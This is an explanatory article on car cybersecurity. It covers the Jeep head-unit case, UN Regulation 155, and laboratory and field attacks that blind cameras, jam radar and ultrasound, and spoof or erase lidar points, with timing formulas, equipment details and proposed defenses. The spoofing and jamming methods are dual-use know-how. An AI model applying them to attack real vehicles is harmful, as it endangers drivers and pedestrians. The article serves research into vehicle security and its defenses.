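According to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit*, the trial court accepted that owners might have a claim if they could prove that the recall had left flaws in place and that these flaws lowered the value of their cars. The court let the case proceed as a class action, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It* puts the classes at 220,000 drivers in Michigan, Missouri and Illinois.

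But the owners never produced evidence that they had overpaid. The trial court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2022. According to Justia's summary of *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), plaintiffs can rely on allegations of harm at the start of a lawsuit but need evidence once the defendant challenges those allegations on the facts.

The ruling left open whether the head unit was defective. It also did not rule out an overpayment claim from owners who can document one, perhaps with prices from before and after a disclosure. NHTSA could press for a recall because of what might happen, while owners suing over the same flaw had to prove a loss they had already suffered.

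### An international standard and a binding regulation

ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, is the closest thing carmakers have to a common security method. According to NHTSA, experts from 82 companies and 16 countries agreed on it. It covers how a company organizes its security work, assesses threats during design, divides responsibility with suppliers, and handles security after the car leaves the factory. It addresses engineers' work more than the car itself, so it doesn't prescribe specific protections for specific parts.

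UN Regulation No. 155 made that kind of work compulsory in much of the world. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020, and it came into force in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not take part in the agreement behind it, so American carmakers are bound by the regulation only for cars they sell elsewhere.

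The regulation takes a manufacturer through these steps:

1. It sets up a cybersecurity management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and reducing risks during development, production and use, including risks that come from suppliers.
2. A national authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate, which is valid for up to three years.
3. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer assesses the risks, builds in protections and tests them.
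4. The authority examines the evidence, tests a vehicle and approves the type. The manufacturer cannot sell the type without this approval.
5. The manufacturer watches for attacks on cars in use, responds to them, and reports to the authority at least once a year.

Under such a system, a manufacturer now has to show that it deals with new threats within a reasonable time. This would have made it harder to leave the flaw found in the Jeep's head unit in January 2014 unfixed in older cars. How strictly the requirement is enforced depends on the authority.

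An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider. It covers network intrusion in detail, including forged messages, malicious software updates and attacks on the carmaker's own servers. It covers false sensor input only in part, listing fake satellite positioning messages and physical tampering with the data a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention lasers aimed at cameras, altered road signs or adversarial examples. A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include all three, but this leaves much to the judgment of the company and its auditor. The voluntary American guidance is therefore more explicit about attacks on perception than the binding international rule.

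### The situation in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after their attack, Miller and Valasek were working for the carmaker General Motors. *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025), their keynote at a USENIX conference that August, covered how the attack happened, what had changed in the industry, and where they expected it to go.

An attacker may no longer need to break into the car itself. Carmakers now let owners unlock, start and locate their vehicles through online services, so a flaw in a company's website can expose many models at once. In January 2025 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described such a flaw in Subaru's Starlink service. Through a website meant for employees, they could unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where a car had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report, and could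 do so centrally, without mailing anything to owners. The researchers did not gain control of steering or brakes, so the flaw was more useful to a thief or a stalker than to someone who wanted to cause a crash.

The best official record on malicious takeovers concerns the recalled Chrysler vehicles. In its *ODI Resume* (2016), NHTSA examined 30 reports of thefts or strange behavior that owners blamed on hacking, and confirmed hacking in none of them. Owners filed 26 of the reports after the Wired article, and most involved the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration, but none matched the steering and braking effects that Miller and Valasek had demonstrated.

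This is fairly good evidence that nobody was attacking these cars on a large scale before the repair, but much weaker evidence against a single, careful attack. NHTSA could only review cases in which an owner had noticed something and suspected a hacker, because the cars did not report attacks themselves, as Miller had found with his own.

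## Camera blinding and false lidar echoes in the laboratory, 2015

While Miller and Valasek were working on the Jeep, a group at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tried to mislead a car's sensors without getting into its computers. In a laboratory, Jonathan Petit, Bas Stottelaar, Michael Feiri and Frank Kargl shone lights into a driver-assistance camera and sent false echoes to a lidar. They did most of this work in the second half of 2014, according to SC Magazine's *Blackhat Europe 2015* (2015).

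### The attacker and the two sensors

Petit and colleagues limited their outside attacker to 60 dollars of hardware and the information in the sensors' data sheets. They also required the attack to be brief, leave no trace, do no damage to the sensor, and work on a car at high speed. The attacker may want to cause a crash, disrupt traffic, or make an automated car pull over and stop. Automated cars are supposed to do this when they can no longer drive safely, so an attacker can stop one just by making a sensor appear to have failed.

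The choice of camera and lidar was partly practical. Attacking radar, satellite positioning or tire-pressure sensors in the Netherlands would have required a radio license, and other researchers had already attacked the last two. The choice therefore doesn't show that lidar was the weakest sensor. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who saw Petit present the work in July 2015, writes in Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015) that radar is far easier to compromise, and that Petit agrees.

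The camera was a Mobileye C2-270, which sits behind the windshield. It warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles that are too close, and dims the headlights for oncoming traffic, but it does not brake or steer. The lidar was an ibeo LUX 3, which scans a field of up to 110 degrees in four layers, to a range of 200 meters. It can also group points into objects, then label and track those objects. Its manufacturer, Ibeo, supported the research and later commented on the proposed defenses.

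### How sudden light defeats automatic exposure

An image sensor can register a limited range of brightness. To keep the picture within that range, a camera adjusts its exposure (how long it collects light for each frame) and its gain (how much it amplifies the signal). It counts the pixels at each level of brightness, compares the counts with a target, and corrects both settings for the following frames. The picture takes a moment to settle. A faster correction would shorten this delay but make the picture flicker with every small change in the light.

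A camera's automatic exposure and gain control relies on light staying within the range the camera can handle and usually changing gradually, as it does toward the end of a tunnel. An attacker can shine a light so strong that the picture stays white even at the lowest exposure and gain, or repeatedly switch a light on suddenly so that the camera has to keep readjusting.

The researchers tested both methods. For each image, they counted the pixels at each of 256 shades of gray, then calculated the correlation between the counts with the light off and on. A correlation of 1 means the two images had the same distribution of light and dark, and a value near 0 means the distributions had almost nothing in common. This measures blindness only indirectly, because it shows how much the brightness changed and not whether the software could still find a car.

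A cheap red laser pointer, shone steadily at the camera from in front of a checkerboard, hid the pattern. Near-infrared LEDs, whose light people can't see, had a strong effect in the dark but little in a room lit to 250 lux, where the correlation mostly stayed above 0.95. Daylight is many times brighter than this ordinary indoor lighting, so the LEDs would probably affect a camera even less by day. In his master's thesis on the same experiments, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles*, Stottelaar (2015) concludes that near-infrared lights disturbed the camera but could not blind it, while a low-power visible laser could.

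To test sudden light, the researchers replaced the checkerboard with a black curtain, which made the camera as sensitive as possible. Near-infrared light was now much better at blinding the camera, even in the lit room. The table gives the blinding times in seconds.

| Light source | Dark room, 50 cm | Dark room, 200 cm | Lit room, 50 cm | Lit room, 200 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared LED array | 5.30 | 4.67 | 6.00 | 1.33 |
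| Single near-infrared LED | 4.67 | 4.30 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| White LED | 1.67 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ultraviolet LED | 0.67 | none measured | 0.97 | none measured |

In the best-known of these results, the LED array blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds in the dark at 50 cm. The array was on for about five of those seconds, and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after the light went out. The camera therefore failed to adapt for as long as the light was on, but a brief flash would not have blinded it for five seconds. The other long times may also depend on when the researchers switched the light off, which would explain why they do not fall steadily with distance. In the dark, the array blinded the camera for 5.47 seconds at 1 meter, 1.67 seconds at 1.5 meters and 4.67 seconds at 2 meters.

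The researchers recorded an infinite blinding time for the laser. They measured how long the picture took to start recovering, so this probably only means that the camera never adapted to the beam. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the same laser as a way to blind a camera temporarily. Auto Connected Car News' *Self-driving cars spoofed with light beams and $60 device* (2015) reports that in some cases the camera "never recovers", which sounds like permanent damage.

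They also tested the complete device. They placed a tablet in front of the camera, played footage from a car's dashboard, and simulated a speed of 130 km/h. The camera's display worked normally and reported the vehicle ahead when the laser was off, but went blank when it was on.

This is the strongest camera result because it includes the software that recognizes vehicles. But the system that failed only warned the driver, who could still have seen the car. The same failure would be far worse in a vehicle that relied on its camera to drive, since a car at 130 km/h covers 36 meters every second.

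Hitting the camera of a moving car would also be much harder. The laser beam was about 1.5 mm wide at half a meter, and the camera's lens was about 5 mm wide. The researchers thought a person would struggle to aim this precisely and suggested that an attacker could use a device that tracks the target automatically.

### How a lidar turns time into distance

A lidar pulse travels to an object and back, so in the time Δ*t* between sending the pulse and receiving its echo, light covers twice the distance *d* to the object. With *c* as the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second,

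*d* = *c* Δ*t* / 2

An echo from a wall 1 meter away returns after about 6.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). For an object at the ibeo's maximum range of 200 meters, the light has to travel 400 meters:

Δ*t* = 2 × 200 m / (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ≈ 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ s

The lidar therefore has to detect incoming light for at least 1.33 microseconds (millionths of a second) after each pulse, or it will miss the most distant objects in its range. It then ignores all incoming light until it sends the next pulse. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that this cutoff prevents a late echo of one pulse from being mistaken for an early echo of the next.

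The ibeo lidar's pulses carried no identifying code, so it could accept any suitable pulse that arrived during its listening time as an echo. It also accepted up to three echoes for each pulse, which helps it detect objects in bad weather. It could therefore report a false echo alongside the real one.

### From a copied pulse to a false wall

The simplest lidar attack in the paper is a relay. A light detector picks up the lidar's pulse and immediately triggers a laser that sends a similar pulse back. The only real object ahead was a wall 1 meter away, but during the attack the lidar also reported objects at 20 and 50 meters. The detector and the laser don't have to be in the same place. In principle, an attacker at the roadside could pick up pulses from one car and send them to another.

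To control where the false object appears, the attacker adds a delay. Suppose the attacker's equipment is at distance *s* from the lidar and waits for a time *τ* before responding. The light takes 2*s*/*c* to travel there and back, so the lidar calculates

*d* = *s* + *c τ* / 2

Each additional 100 nanoseconds of delay moves the false object 15 meters farther away. From 1 meter away, the attacker needs a total delay of about 327 nanoseconds to make an object appear at 50 meters. If the delay is too long, the pulse arrives after the lidar has stopped accepting echoes and has no effect.

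The researchers used two pulse generators to set the delay and the number of pulses. They first produced one copy of the wall at about 50 meters, then several at once, at 40, 50 and 70 meters. The lidar recorded the nearest copy as a second echo and the others as a mixture of second and third echoes.

The detector cost 65 cents and the laser $43.25, together well under the $60 limit. But the setup also included an oscilloscope and the two generators, laboratory instruments that the limit evidently didn't cover. Petit said a hobbyist's computer such as a Raspberry Pi could replace the pulse generator, according to Geo Week News' *How to Hack an Automotive LiDAR for $60*. That is plausible, but the published results came from the laboratory instruments.

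The researchers then repeated the test with the lidar's object tracking switched on. The tracker labeled the false walls "unknown big" and sometimes "car", although the researchers hadn't designed the signal to look like a car. It also gave one false wall three different identification numbers in less than half a second, because it kept treating the wall as a new object.

Petit and colleagues conclude that a lidar can classify false objects and "(tentatively)" track them. The evidence for classification is good, but the tracker clearly did not track the wall as a single object. This matters because a car uses tracking to work out where an object is heading. In another demonstration, they made false objects reverse direction from one frame to the next. They thought this could confuse a car's decision system, although the tracker had no difficulty with it.

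### The 64-nanosecond delay

None of the false objects appeared closer than 20 meters, and the copied walls began at about 40 meters. Petit and colleagues attribute this to their cables and circuits, which added a delay of 64 nanoseconds, "corresponding to the 20 meters". By the round-trip formula, it corresponds to only half as much:

*c τ* / 2 = (3 × 10⁸ m/s × 64 × 10⁻⁹ s) / 2 = 9.6 m

Light travels about 19 meters in 64 nanoseconds, so the paper probably did not halve that distance for the round trip, although it accounted for the round trip correctly in the 1.33-microsecond listening time. With equipment 1 meter from the lidar, a delay of 64 nanoseconds should have put the false object at 10.6 meters, and an object at 20 meters requires about 127 nanoseconds. Either the real delay was about twice the stated one, or the 64 nanoseconds covered only part of the circuit.

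The error doesn't change the lidar's readings, but it affects how close a false object could appear with the same circuit. At 130 km/h, a car reaches an object 20 meters away in about 0.55 seconds and one 10.6 meters away in about 0.29 seconds.

Even with faster electronics, an attacker who waits for each pulse before responding couldn't create an object closer than his own equipment, because the delay *τ* in the formula for *d* can't be negative. Shin and colleagues consider this a critical weakness of the 2015 attack, because the most threatening object in front of the car would then be the attacker. They showed in 2017, on a different lidar, that an attacker can get around this limit.

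### Ghost pedestrians and attacks from 100 meters

The press reported the lidar attack in September 2015, about two months before Petit presented it at the Black Hat Europe conference in Amsterdam. Many reports relied on an interview he had given to IEEE Spectrum, and several of their claims go beyond those in the paper.

Geo Week News reports that Petit faked cars and pedestrians and made them move. The paper describes copies of a wall, which the tracker sometimes labeled "car", but no pedestrian. However, Popular Science quotes Petit himself as claiming that he could do the same with "a pedestrian or a wall", so reporters did not invent the pedestrian.

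TechSpot reports that the device can fool cars from up to 330 feet, or about 100 meters, and Popular Science that the method "worked" at up to about 300 feet, but the researchers did no range tests with the lidar. Their laser could reach 100 meters, which might be enough for jamming, but a relay also has to receive the lidar's pulses. The paper estimates that neighboring pulses are 1.47 meters apart at that distance. The detector was only 5 mm wide and would probably miss them. An attacker could add more detectors, at a higher cost.

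Even if a relay worked at 100 meters, it could only create false objects at least 100 meters from the car, which would give a driver or an automated car nearly three seconds to respond at 130 km/h. With the methods in the paper, a relay at that distance therefore could not place a phantom directly in front of the car. ITS International gives a range of 20 to 350 meters for the false obstacles. For a false object to appear at 350 meters, the lidar would have to accept echoes for 2.33 microseconds, much longer than its stated range of 200 meters requires.

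The Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015) was more careful, and noted that Petit had tested only one version of lidar. It also quoted his claim that he could "spoof thousands of objects" and keep the tracker from following real ones. The tracker he tested could follow at most 65 objects, so filling it would have taken far fewer than thousands. But the paper describes this overload as something an attacker could do, and reports no more than three false walls.

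### Whether a car would have reacted

Physics Today's *Self-driving cars could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015), summarizing a BBC report, states that the illusion made the car slow down or stop. The experiments did not use a car, and Petit and colleagues acknowledged that they would need access to a complete driving system to check whether a false obstacle would make a car brake or change its route.

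Petit states this limit more clearly in his conference slides, *Self-Driving and Connected Cars* (2015), than the paper does. He writes that falsifying the lidar's raw data in a laboratory is possible, but that stable false objects in real driving "could not be demonstrated". The slides' diagram of the lidar system includes a step that validates tracked objects before the car's controls use them. A false wall whose identity keeps changing might well fail this test.

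The false walls could still be dangerous, because a cautious driving program might brake for anything solid in its lane, even if it had not detected the same object a tenth of a second earlier. The laboratory results can't settle this, because that depends on software the researchers did not have. Other groups later tested such attacks on driving software and on moving cars.

Templeton agreed that the attack was real but thought it "not a particularly frightening one", because the attacker has to be near the car and in most cases would only make it brake for no reason, which anyone can do by throwing a ball onto the road. He described the false objects as appearing in front of a real one, but in the published paper they appeared behind it, so the 2015 result is weaker than his account suggests.

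Templeton's comparison with a ball is fair for a single false obstacle, but it fits the other attacks less well. Blinding a camera or overloading a tracker can make a car miss a real object. Templeton calls this a far more serious error, although he expects well-designed software to notice when its tracker is full. According to SC Magazine, Petit was concerned that a fully automated car has no driver to detect the attack.

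### The proposed defenses and their costs

The simplest proposed defense for cameras is to add more of them with overlapping views, since a narrow laser beam can hit only one at a time. The cameras take up space and must stay precisely aligned, capture images at the same moment and use the same exposure. A military laser with a beam up to 12 cm wide might still hit several at once.

A removable filter could block near-infrared light by day, but the camera would have to remove it at night for infrared night vision. The filter also would not block the red laser, the most effective light in the tests. If the camera applied the filter automatically whenever it detected an attack, an attacker could make it switch back and forth repeatedly. Petit and colleagues also suggest lenses that darken in intense light, which would not affect pictures taken in low light. These changes would all make the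 camera more expensive, and carmakers watch such costs closely.

The proposals for lidar are below. The first four need only new software.

| Defense | Intended effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send pulses at random intervals | The attacker can't predict the next pulse | Difficult in a rotating lidar, which turns at a constant speed and must know the exact angle of each pulse |
| Skip some pulses | An echo without a pulse reveals an attack | A few missing points in each scan |
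| Measure each point several times | Inconsistent distances reveal random jamming | Four measurements per point cut 50 scans a second to 12.5; no help against synchronized pulses |
| Shorten the listening time | Late false echoes have no effect | Halving it reduces the range from 200 to 100 meters |
| Add a lidar with another wavelength | The attacker has to fool both | More hardware, and some wavelengths have a shorter range |
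| Compare measurements with nearby cars | An attack probably affects only one car | Nearby cars could send false data |

Repeated measurement is harder at high speed because the car moves farther between scans. At 130 km/h, it travels about 0.7 meters between scans at a rate of 50 per second and 2.9 meters at 12.5 per second. The software would have to correct for this movement before comparing the distances.

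A shorter listening time works best against an attacker at the roadside, who then has to be closer to the car. It is less useful against someone driving just ahead, who can stay within range. It also removes only distant false objects. By the formula for *d*, the close ones, which leave the car the least time to respond, come from echoes that still arrive within the shorter listening time.

Random timing was the most popular proposed defense. Templeton expected variations of a few nanoseconds to turn any false object into a cloud of noise. Ibeo was already preparing to use random timing, and made the same argument in Petit's slides. The argument is convincing for an attacker who has to predict the next pulse, but less convincing for a relay that responds to each pulse it receives, because the relay's delay starts with that pulse. Skipping pulses has the same weakness, since a relay that receives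 nothing sends nothing back.

Ibeo considered some of the other defenses unnecessary or already in place. It said its track validation served the same purpose as repeated measurement, its lidars already adjusted their maximum range to the situation, and its current systems could follow 1,023 objects instead of 65. It considered a second wavelength possible but did not prefer it. The slides include no tests of these claims, and Petit and colleagues had not tested their own proposals either.

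A car can also compare readings from different kinds of sensors. Geo Week News gives the example of a lidar that reports a hundred cars ahead when the camera and radar report none, in which case the car can reject the lidar reading. This works well against a false object that only one sensor reports, but less well if the attacker blinds the camera while sending false echoes to the lidar, because the camera can then no longer contradict them. The researchers planned to attack several sensors at once, and Stottelaar's thesis already includes one attack on the software that combines their data.

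A year later, *Automated Vehicles Security* (Petit, 2016) still listed redundancy as the main defense for lidar, radar and ultrasound. Petit still planned to test whether he could create a false object for a moving lidar. He expected a partly automated car under attack to return control to its driver and a fully automated one to stop, so even a car that detects an attack may do what the attacker wanted.

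## Sensor attacks on complete vehicles since 2016

In August 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, tried sensor attacks on a complete car, a Tesla Model S. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, they aimed sound, radio waves and light at the kinds of sensor used by Autopilot, the car's driver assistance system. The car had no lidar, so the work mostly covers ultrasonic sensors and radar, which Petit's group had left out.

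### The Tesla tests

An ultrasonic sensor in a car's bumper sends out a short burst of sound and times the first echo. It detects obstacles up to about 2 meters away, and cars use it mainly for parking. Yan and colleagues jammed such sensors with continuous ultrasound. Of the eight models tested in the laboratory, some registered any loud sound as an echo and so reported an obstacle right in front of them. The others raised their detection threshold to filter out the steady sound as background noise. The real echo no longer reached that threshold, so these sensors reported no obstacle.

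The cars in the study, from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla, all failed in the second and more dangerous way. When the Tesla was parking itself, or driving itself with the driver outside, it ignored a real obstacle and hit it. This was the only attack in the paper that the researchers tried on a moving Tesla. For this attack, the jammer had to be within 1 meter of the car, although it could suppress the parking display from 10 meters away.

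Spoofing was harder because a false pulse has to arrive before the first real echo, and the car varies the time between its bursts. The researchers sent a pulse every few milliseconds so that some would arrive at the right time. The Tesla then displayed nonexistent obstacles or shifting distances, but the readings were mostly random.

In the radar tests, the Tesla was parked 2 to 3 meters from a stationary cart of equipment, which the dashboard showed as a vehicle ahead. The vehicle disappeared from the display whenever the researchers switched on a transmitter in the radar's frequency band, and came back when they switched it off, whether or not Autopilot was on. Because the car was stationary, the tests couldn't show whether Autopilot would have failed to brake. The evidence for radar spoofing is weaker. While adjusting the jamming signal, the researchers "happened to observe" the displayed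 distance changing periodically. Shin and colleagues credit the researchers only with jamming the radar.

The camera was on a laboratory bench, facing a test board. An LED whitened the whole picture, and a laser blinded the camera for about 3 seconds. A few seconds of laser light from within half a meter permanently damaged the camera. An infrared LED had no effect, probably because the camera filtered out infrared light.

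The paper describes no blinding test on the car itself, but CleanTechnica's *Researchers Expose Potential Tesla Model S Autopilot Vulnerabilities* (2016), quoting Wired, reports that when the team tried to jam the camera, Autopilot shut down and alerted the driver to take the wheel. If so, the car handled a blinded camera much better than jammed parking sensors.

### False points closer than the attacker

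In 2017, Shin and colleagues made false points appear closer to the lidar than the attacker's own equipment, which Petit's relay could not do. They attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar. Because it fires at regular intervals, they could use one pulse to predict the next and time their false echo to arrive soon after that next pulse was fired.

Suppose the lidar fires every *T* seconds, the attacker is at distance *s*, and the false point should appear at distance *d*. Leaving aside delays in the equipment and the lidar's rotation, the attacker has to wait for

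*τ* = *nT* + 2(*d* − *s*)/*c*

after receiving a pulse, where *n* is the number of firings to skip. If the false point is closer than the attacker, the second term is negative. With *n* = 0, the attacker would have to respond before receiving anything. With *n* = 1 or more, the total delay is positive and the attack is possible. For example, an attacker 12 meters away who wants a point to appear at 5 meters has to fire about 47 nanoseconds before the lidar's next pulse reaches him. This only works if he can predict that pulse.

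Shin and colleagues created false points between the lidar and a device 12 meters away, but they could create at most ten, in a strip 2 degrees wide. They argued that this was still dangerous because at 55 meters, the braking distance at 60 mph, 2 degrees covers 1.9 meters, about the width of a car. They had no object-recognition software, so they could not test whether a car would treat ten points as an obstacle.

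They also blinded the lidar. A weak infrared laser filled part of its view with random points, while a stronger one erased everything in that direction, including a metal plate in front of the sensor. When the strong light hit the lidar's curved glass at an angle, false points appeared in a different direction from the laser. An attacker in the next lane might therefore be able to create false points in the victim's lane.

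### Deceiving Apollo's object detector

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether false lidar points could make real driving software detect an obstacle. They tried to make Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, detect a nonexistent vehicle about 5 meters ahead.

With better equipment than Shin's, they could create about 100 false points on the same model of lidar, 60 of them reliably, in a strip 8 degrees wide. They recorded these points indoors and used software to add them to lidar data from streets in Sunnyvale, California. Apollo detected no false obstacle, even when they tried 100 different directions around the car and then 100 random arrangements of 160 points. A real car at close range reflects many more points over a much wider angle, so the false points were probably too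 few, and covered too narrow an angle, to resemble one.

Apollo divides the scene, viewed from above, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells rather than comparing the points with the shape of a whole car. It reduces each cell to eight features, such as the number of points and their average and maximum height. A neural network uses these features to estimate how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. The software keeps the cells that score above 0.5, groups them into candidate objects, and discards groups in which the network has too little confidence.

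This gives an attacker a smaller target. A single false point can set a cell's maximum height, for example, and a few well-placed points can change the scores of several cells. Cao and colleagues searched for such placements by solving an optimization problem:

minimize *L*(*x* ⊕ *t′*; *M*)

*x* contains the features of the real scene, *t′* contains those of the false points, and ⊕ combines the two as Apollo would. *M* is the neural network, and *L* is a score that falls as Apollo gets closer to reporting the false obstacle. The search could use only points that the laser equipment could produce. It could move them nearer or farther, rotate them around the lidar, or change their height.

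Standard optimization succeeded only 30 percent of the time. It improves a placement in small steps, so it often stopped at a placement that no small step could improve, even when a much better one existed elsewhere. The researchers therefore sampled many starting positions and optimized from those, which raised the success rate to about 75 percent. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that this figure is for Apollo 2.5, and that an attack counted as successful if the network's confidence in the false vehicle passed the default threshold.

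In Apollo's simulator, with recorded driving data, the false obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and prevented a car stopped at a red light from ever leaving the intersection. These results connect false lidar points to driving decisions, which the 2015 work could not do. But the connection has gaps, because the laser test took place indoors, software added the points to the street scenes, and the driving was simulated. The attack was also white-box.

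This attack depends on AI more than any other in this section. The false points do not look like a car, and they work only because of how the model responds to them. Later attackers had less need for such precision. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, reports that one group's equipment could inject thousands of points with the right shape and position.

### Newer lidars and moving cars

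By then, some manufacturers had added random timing or pulse coding to their lidars. Ibeo was already preparing random timing in 2015. With pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, the lidar sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers introduced both methods to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also make spoofing harder.

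In 2024, Takami Sato of the University of California, Irvine, presented tests of nine commercial lidars that found weaknesses in both older and newer generations, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. For the newer ones, his group used an attack that does not require predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker fires pulses much more often than the lidar does, so nearly every measurement picks up false echoes, and random points replace real objects. This hid five parked sedans from a detector.

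In earlier tests the target had moved at 5 km/h at most. To attack a faster car, the lasers must stay aimed at its lidar, and at 100 meters an error of 1 degree misses by about 1.7 meters. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues solved this problem in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. They used an infrared camera to find the lidar by the light it emits, and a motor to keep the attack lasers pointed at it. The device cost about $2,300, plus $11,400 for a laptop and laboratory instruments. The researchers think cheaper parts could replace some of this equipment.

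On a private road, they drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, starting the attack from about 110 meters away. The pedestrian stood 2 meters outside the lane for safety. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100 percent minus the paper's detection rates, and the comparison assumes "attack success" means the detector missed the pedestrian.

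| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without pulse coding, attacked | Same lidar, no attack | Lidar with pulse coding, attacked | Same lidar, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

With the lidar that lacked pulse coding, the detector normally found the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 meters. Under attack, it almost never did until the car was within 20 meters, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

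The result for the lidar with pulse coding is much weaker at close range, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 meters, the attack had no measurable effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success there mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. The attack had a clear effect at 40 meters and beyond, where the detector worked fairly well without an attack but missed the pedestrian in every measurement during one.

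A human presumably drove the car in these tests, since software did not control it. To test the attacks on a vehicle that software did control, the researchers used a small automated vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 meters before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. With the attack, it did not detect the inflatable car and drove into it at 5 km/h. In a second test, an attack created a false wall while the vehicle was driving at 15 km/h, and the vehicle stopped and did not move while the attack continued.

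This showed that false lidar data can make a real vehicle stop or crash, which had been an open question since 2015. However, the vehicle was slow, and its lidar was an older model with a predictable firing pattern. The vehicle detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, so the crash did not depend on a weakness in a learned model. Sato and colleagues think the same would very likely happen at higher speeds, which is plausible given the 60 km/h tests, but they did not show it. They acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defenses, and they notified companies before publishing.

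### How much the lidar defenses helped

Random timing works well against attacks like Shin's and Cao's. Sato and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to synchronize with a lidar that has no predictable firing pattern, so an attacker can't make a chosen shape appear at a chosen place. It doesn't stop a simple relay like Petit's, and it does little against rapid pulses, which don't have to be synchronized.

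Pulse coding was more effective against rapid pulses, which succeeded only 2.1 percent of the time in the 2024 tests. In 2025, Sato and colleagues found that the same method removed at most about 20 percent of the points on two lidars with pulse coding. A third lidar used coding so simple that the original attack still worked.

The weakness in the coding is that the lidar can't demand a perfect match between the gaps. If it tolerates an error of *T*ₐ and the attacker's pulses are *T*ₚ apart, then the chance that a false pair passes is, in the ideal case,

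*P* = min(1, *T*ₐ/*T*ₚ)

If the tolerance is a tenth of the interval between the attacker's pulses, about one false echo in ten gets through, and once the interval is shorter than the tolerance, all of them do. The attacker therefore needs to fire faster, but this overheats the laser and weakens its light until the lidar registers the real echoes instead. Sato and colleagues avoided this by firing at full speed only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which left the laser idle for up to 97 percent of the time.

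In stationary tests, this adapted attack removed 100 percent of the points on one lidar with pulse coding and 96 percent on another, within an area 20 degrees wide. Over a width of 60 degrees, it removed 90 and 38 percent. Pulse coding did not stop the attack, but the attacker needed more complex equipment and had to know roughly when the lidar was scanning the target. More elaborate codes would require more laser pulses, which could endanger people's eyes or reduce the lidar's range.

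According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), rapid pulses remain an unsolved problem, and existing measures can't prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. False points look statistically the same as real ones, so software that receives only the finished points can't recover the scene. The paper proposes using the full waveform, the light signal that the lidar receives before converting it into points.

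Sato and colleagues, however, expect such an attack to be easy to detect because it fills part of the view with an unusual random pattern. Both views can be right, since a car may detect that something is wrong in one direction without being able to distinguish which points there are real. It can then slow down, but it still can't determine whether a pedestrian is ahead.

### Whether several sensors solve the problem

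An automated car's sensors can correct one another only if they cover the same area at the same time and the software compares them. Having several kinds of sensor is therefore not enough to stop these attacks, although people usually reply that an attacker is unlikely to fool them all. The Tesla had a radar and a camera, but it still hit obstacles when the researchers jammed its ultrasonic sensors. The paper does not explain why the other sensors didn't help, but the car probably relied on ultrasound alone at parking distances.

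Shin and colleagues argue that combining sensors can't be a complete solution because researchers have successfully attacked each type. They have, but fooling a camera and a lidar at the same time, with results that agree, is harder than fooling each in a separate experiment. Sato and colleagues call sensor fusion "far from being sufficient" as a defense, partly because their attack worked on a real driving system. But the system they describe used its lidar to detect objects, so the resulting crash is weak evidence about a car that also checks a camera.

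A vehicle's sensors can disagree about whether an object is present. Suppose a camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar does not. If the software brakes only when both detect something, an attacker can make the car drive on by hiding the pedestrian from either one. If it brakes when either does, an attacker can stop the car by making one sensor detect a false object. No rule for two equally trusted sensors protects against both attacks. A third sensor could break the tie if it can detect the object and has not been attacked too.

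An attacker can also keep the sensors from disagreeing. Power Systems Design (2022) describes work at Duke University in which false lidar data made objects seem closer or farther away than they were, and the combined camera and lidar system did not detect the attack. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so its data are little help in detecting that the lidar has put a real car at the wrong distance. The Duke researchers suggest that cars may need cameras that can measure depth, or data from nearby cars. Either would add an independent measurement of distance.

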